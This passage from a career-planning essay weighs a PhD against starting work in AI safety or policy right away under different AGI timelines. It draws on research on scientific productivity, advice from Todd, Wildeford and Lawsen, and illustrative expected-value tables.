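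The study compared professors of different ages at one time, so the younger ones may have looked better because they had survived tougher competition for jobs. Thelwall and Fairclough (2020), in *All downhill from the PhD?*, avoided this problem by following 5,825 American researchers who first published in 2001 and were still publishing at least 15 years later. Their early papers received more citations than the US average for their field and year, and their latest papers received fewer. Some of the final drop may be because the researchers hadn't yet had time to cite their latest papers themselves. Thelwall and Fairclough left out anyone who had ever published a paper with more than ten authors. This rule excluded most of the long-term researchers and would exclude many people who work on large AI models.

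Older scientists also write fewer papers that redirect their field, at least by the usual measure, the disruption index. *The Longevity of Innovation* (2026) covers 87,419 scientists with careers of 40 years or more. Their chance of writing one of the most disruptive 5% of papers fell as their careers went on. However, scientists who had moved between many fields were about as disruptive late in their careers as specialists were early on. It isn't clear how much this matters, because *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) presents evidence that the index mostly measures something other than the capacity for foundational work.

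An individual can't rely on the average curve anyway. In the standard story, output rises quickly to an early peak and then declines slowly. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) tested this story on 2,453 computer science professors at American universities and found that it clearly fitted only a fifth of them.

None of these studies compares people who trained with similar people who went straight to work, so none measures what a PhD adds. They show that researchers produce more after ten or fifteen years of research, but a graduate who starts work now would get that experience too. To justify the delay, the PhD has to put her further ahead than the same number of years in a job would, which is a much harder test than putting her ahead of a new graduate.

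### Todd's crossing curves

In his May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd compared a new graduate with someone who has spent ten years working up to an influential position in government. He guessed that the second person might help 10 or even 100 times as much. The graduate could therefore do more good by preparing for AGI in the medium term, even though she might be too late. But work on AI is becoming less neglected, so the same effort achieves less over time. Todd concluded that a person's best year comes when her rising ability crosses the falling leverage of the work.

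His rule needs a small correction. Ability and leverage have different units, so the point where two such lines cross on a graph depends on how somebody draws the axes. What she wants to maximise is their product:

**Value of a year's work = ability × leverage**

The product keeps growing as long as ability rises by a larger factor each year than leverage falls, and it peaks when the two factors are equal. Suppose a year's work is worth 15% more if she does it one year earlier, a figure in the middle of the range Todd gave for community-building. A tenfold rise in ability over ten years is 26% a year, well above 15%. A fivefold rise over twenty years is only 8% a year, so her first year would be her most valuable.

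Earnings give a rough idea of how ability grows at different ages. US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures quoted by 80,000 Hours show annual growth of 6.5% between 18 and 24, 3.3% between 25 and 34, 1.9% between 35 and 44, and 0.1% between 45 and 54. This fits Todd's advice that younger people should usually concentrate on medium timelines, while established people who can't gain much more career capital can concentrate on short ones. But even the fastest of these rates is well below 15%, so ordinary progress wouldn't justify waiting if early work really earned a premium that large. The graduate would need something like Todd's climb through government, for which Todd offered no data.

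In the same month, Todd also said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Your Biggest Lever*, that the date that matters to a career planner is when she could have the most impact, which may not be when AGI arrives. For someone focused on AI, the best years are probably those just before and just after AGI. If AI then improves slowly, there might still be a lot for her to do 10 or 15 years later. He suggests that everyone plan over at least five to ten years.

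He added that someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive makes up the lost output in roughly four or five years. If she produces nothing during the training year, she needs exactly five more years to catch up (5 × 0.2 = 1), so she would still be slightly behind at the end of a five-year horizon that includes the training. If she produces a quarter of her usual output while training, she needs less than four more years.

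### Becoming an expert in a year

Wildeford objects to six-year PhDs because the next few years may matter most, and he thinks people can learn enough for policy work much faster. AI policy consists of many small problems, some so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start. A focused person can read nearly everything about one of the narrower problems within a few months. Wildeford has seen many people he describes as smart but not extraordinary go from knowing very little to being a top expert in some niche, and contributing significantly to policy, in about 12 months.

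He doesn't say how many people tried and failed, and he is much less likely to have heard of those who did. Being the leading expert on a narrow question also doesn't give someone the authority to decide it. A 24-year-old who knows more than anyone else about export controls on chips may get a minister to listen, but the minister is the one who signs the order.

Other examples suggest he is at least right about what is possible. According to 80,000 Hours, Daniel Ziegler could already program when he left college. He asked Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, how to get into AI safety. He and a housemate spent six weeks reading 20 to 30 important papers and practising the main algorithms, and Ziegler then got a job on OpenAI's safety team. Rashida Polk had been a nurse for eight years when she joined a fellowship that moves people into technology policy. In under two years she was working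 on congressional hearings about the origins of COVID-19.

Todd recommends a similar route for people who want to move into AI safety within months. He suggests taking a short course, asking people in the field what would put them in the best position for a particular job in three months, applying widely, and producing a piece of real work to show employers. He warns that many of these jobs are very competitive. Someone who gets no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill in another field and then try again.

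If a year of training is enough, it is a much better alternative to a long PhD than an entry-level job with no training. The graduate's choice between training and starting now is then partly between long and short training.

### An example that depends on one number

In 2026, a first-year university student published a calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum that came out strongly in favour of long preparation. The student compared sprinting into technical AI research with staying at university to build foundations, on two equally likely timelines:

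| | Short timeline | Medium timeline | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Slow investment | 0 | 50 | 25 |

The student's arithmetic is right, and someone would have to be about 91% confident in short timelines before the sprint was the better bet. The student said the numbers were invented and invited readers to replace them. But the result depends almost entirely on the value of 50 given to slow investment on a medium timeline, which is 25 times the sprint's value.

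Todd's guess of 10 to 100 times is weaker support for such a number than it seems, because he was comparing a new graduate with somebody ten years further on. On a medium timeline, the person who sprinted would also have those ten years, and would have spent them working in the field. The right comparison is between two people of the same age who prepared differently.

| Value of slow investment on a medium timeline | Compared with the sprint | Confidence in short timelines at which the sprint becomes better |
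|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 times | 91% |
| 10 | 5 times | 62% |
| 4 | 2 times | 29% |

At the student's even odds, slow investment comes out ahead if it yields more than 7 units on the medium timeline. That is 3.5 times what the sprint yields, which is within the range of two to five times that 80,000 Hours gives for progress over a whole career. A few years of preparation would therefore have to produce as much progress as most people make over decades of work. This is possible if a degree opens up a job she couldn't otherwise get, but unlikely if it only makes her better at a job she could have had anyway.

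The 2 for sprinting is questionable too. The student assumed a person who sprints would run out of money and lack deep foundations if AGI took longer. But someone who contributed 5 units in the first few years would normally keep contributing, and could go back to university if she needed to.

One reader of the essay objected that it treated people as able to learn anything. The most impressive people this reader had worked with all felt drawn to their own specialised field, which made learning easier and kept them going for years. On that view, a graduate who loves research might get far more out of a PhD than the average student, and she couldn't work out how much more from a general figure.

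### Two paths over thirty years

A fuller calculation needs output for every year of a career. The numbers below are illustrative. On Path A, a person starts work at once and produces 1 unit of good a year for 30 years. On Path B, she trains for five years, producing 0.25 units a year, and then produces 2 units a year for the remaining 25 years. AGI has an 80% chance of arriving at the end of year 3, a 15% chance at the end of year 8, and a 5% chance at the end of year 25.

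These are very short timelines. In early 2026, Kokotajlo forecast only a 28% chance of AGI within about three years. Clark's forecast is closer to these timelines, with a 60% chance by the end of 2028, but it is for AI that can do AI research by itself, which on most definitions would come before AGI.

If work after AGI is worth nothing, the two paths compare as follows:

| AGI arrives after | Probability | Path A: start now | Path B: train first |
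|---|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 80% | 3 | 0.75 |
| Year 8 | 15% | 8 | 7.25 |
| Year 25 | 5% | 25 | 41.25 |
| **Expected value** | | **4.85** | **3.75** |

Path B overtakes Path A only if AGI arrives late in year 9 or later. If AGI arrives at the end of year 8, three years after the training ends, Path B is still slightly behind. Training is therefore better only in the late-arrival case, which has a 5% chance and adds 0.81 units to Path B's expected value relative to Path A's. The other two cases subtract 1.91 units, so Path A leads by 1.1 units overall.

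If work after AGI has some value, each path gains w times its output after AGI. The result depends on how long such work stays useful, so the next table shows one version in which every later year of the career counts and another in which only the first five years after AGI count. It also shows the effect of valuing a year's work 15% more when it is done one year earlier.

| Which years after AGI count | Premium for early work | Path A | Path B | Path B draws level at |
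|---|---|---|---|---|
| All later years | None | 4.85 + 25.15w | 3.75 + 47.50w | w = 0.05 |
| First five years | None | 4.85 + 5.00w | 3.75 + 7.20w | w = 0.5 |
| All later years | 15% a year | 3.25 + 4.30w | 1.47 + 6.89w | w = 0.7 |
| First five years | 15% a year | 3.25 + 2.22w | 1.47 + 2.72w | w = 3.5 |

The break-even value differs seventyfold between the top and bottom rows, even though every row has the same odds of AGI and the same training effect. The earlier illustrative estimate of w for a newcomer was 0.46 in the first years after AGI and averaged about 0.33 over 30 years. On these estimates, if early work carries no premium, she should train first when all later years count, and the choice is nearly a tie when only five do. With the premium, she should start now in both cases.

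The premium has such a large effect because doubling her output in five years means increasing it by 14.9% a year, which a 15% premium cancels almost exactly. With the premium, a unit of output in year 6 is worth half as much as one in year 1, so her first year after training is worth about the same as her first year would have been on Path A. If AGI never came, Path B's output over the 30 years would be worth 71% more than Path A's without the premium, but only 11% more with it.

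Whether she should apply the premium depends on her work. 80,000 Hours points out that movement builders and people who communicate ideas get compounding returns, which gives them more reason to hurry. For AI safety research, it thinks the total amount done before AGI matters most. The top half of the table is therefore more relevant to a researcher, and the bottom half to a recruiter.

### When AGI arrives in the middle of training

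Almost everyone who doubts that later work is worthless would set w above the break-even value of 0.05, so for them the calculation favors training. But that value depends on an odd assumption about the most likely case, in which AGI arrives after year 3 and the person on Path B still has two years of training left. The calculation assumes that she finishes it anyway and then produces twice as much as someone on Path A for 25 years. This case supplies 85% of Path B's gains from work after AGI.

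She might instead leave her course when AGI arrived and take a job producing 1 unit a year, like Path A. The break-even value of w would then rise from 0.05 to about 0.3, or from 0.5 to 1.1 if only the first five years after AGI counted. If nobody wanted half-trained people by then and she stayed at 0.25 units a year, Path B would never catch up, whatever the value of w, because Path A would already be ahead before AGI and would pull further ahead afterwards.

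The last of these possibilities fits the worry that AGI could leave people stuck in whatever position they held when it arrived. Someone who expects that would give the two paths different values of w, because a person who has spent three years in a ministry may be able to use that experience after AGI, while a third-year student may not be able to use her training. The more a person's influence after AGI depends on the position she already holds, the less a high w favours training.

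### What changes the answer most

Path A's lead at w = 0 isn't very secure either. The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the rest as they were, with no premium for early work.

| Changed assumption | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.85 | 3.75 |
| The job yields only 0.5 in each of its first two years | 3.85 | 3.75 |
| The job yields 1.5 a year from year 6 onwards | 5.58 | 3.75 |
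| Training years yield 0.5 each | 4.85 | 4.60 |
| Training raises later output to 3 | 4.85 | 5.20 |
| Training takes two years instead of five | 4.85 | 6.20 |
| AGI after year 3, 8 or 25 has a probability of 60%, 30% or 10% | 6.70 | 6.75 |

With the odds at 60%, 30% and 10%, the paths almost tie, and any positive w then favours Path B. This is mainly because the chance of a late arrival has doubled, and that is the only case in which Path B produces more than Path A before AGI. Kokotajlo's numbers from early 2026 favour training by more. Putting his 28% for the current presidential term on year 3, his 48% for the next two terms on year 8, and the remaining 24% on year 25 gives Path A 10.7 units and Path B 13.6. He has since shortened his forecast, and three dates only roughly approximate a full distribution. Still, someone with views close to his could reasonably choose five years of training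 even if she counted all work after AGI as worthless. If she also applied the 15% premium, Path A would win by 5.0 to 3.8.

Lawsen's point about junior years matters almost as much. If a new employee produces half a unit in each of her first two years, Path A's lead nearly disappears. But if she improves to 1.5 units a year after five years in the job, Path A's lead grows to 1.8, and the break-even value of w rises from 0.05 to 0.17 when all later years count, and from 0.5 to about 3.7 when only five do. Research on scientific careers gives good reason to expect some improvement like this, so the original version of Path A, which assumes the same output for 30 years, understates the value of starting now.

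The length of the training matters more than almost anything else. If Wildeford is right and she could reach 2 units a year after one year of training, she would produce 7.95 units on average before AGI, compared with 4.85 on Path A. If she would produce 1 unit a year after failing the training, it is worth attempting with at least a one-in-five chance of success, or one in three with the 15% premium. This assumes an 80% chance that AGI arrives after year 3 and gives no value to work done after AGI arrives.

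Very large payoffs can also justify long training, but the case is much weaker. Under Todd's lower figure, she would produce 0.25 units a year for ten years, then 10 units a year. The expected value before AGI is 8.5, far more than Path A's 4.85, but 7.6 of those units come from the 5% chance that AGI takes 25 years. She would give up most of her impact in the other 95% of cases for a tenfold gain that nobody has measured. With the 15% premium, the plan is worth half as much as Path A.

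### Changing course

Neither path has to last 30 years. Lawsen noted that leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one, which seems to favour starting the PhD and leaving if timelines shorten. But he added that the clearest evidence of short timelines would be the arrival of AGI itself, when it would be too late to switch. Evidence that AGI is further away usually leaves time to act on it.

Suppose that in the two-path example, she learns after one year exactly when AGI will arrive. If she is training and learns that it will arrive at the end of year 3, she leaves and works for two years. This raises the value of Path B from 3.75 to 4.95, just above the original 4.85 for Path A. If she is working and learns that AGI is 25 years away, she can start her five years of training then. This raises the value of Path A to 5.61, if she can still get a place.

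Starting work first is therefore better in this example if she has at least a 13% chance of getting into the PhD a year later. Most people who could get in now would probably have a much better chance than that. Chughtai applied for PhDs in machine learning after several years of research jobs. Someone who must give up a rare offer, or whose visa depends on being a student, might not have such a good chance.

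She won't actually learn the date after a year, and the evidence she does get may mislead her. Jurkovic has moved the median date he gave in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* back by two years, then returned to the original date. A student who adopted his estimate each time would have had reason to leave her PhD, return to it and leave again within two years.

Setting a date in advance to reconsider is more practical. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* describes how its author promised, before starting, to reassess later. By then the author was unhappy and unproductive and no longer expected the work to have much effect, and the promise made it easier to leave. Wildeford recommends rethinking a plan every few months, because policy ideas that nobody would consider in March 2026 might find support by August. That is too often for someone in the middle of a long experiment, but a PhD student could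 decide now to apply for jobs at the end of her second year and leave if one of the offers is better than staying.
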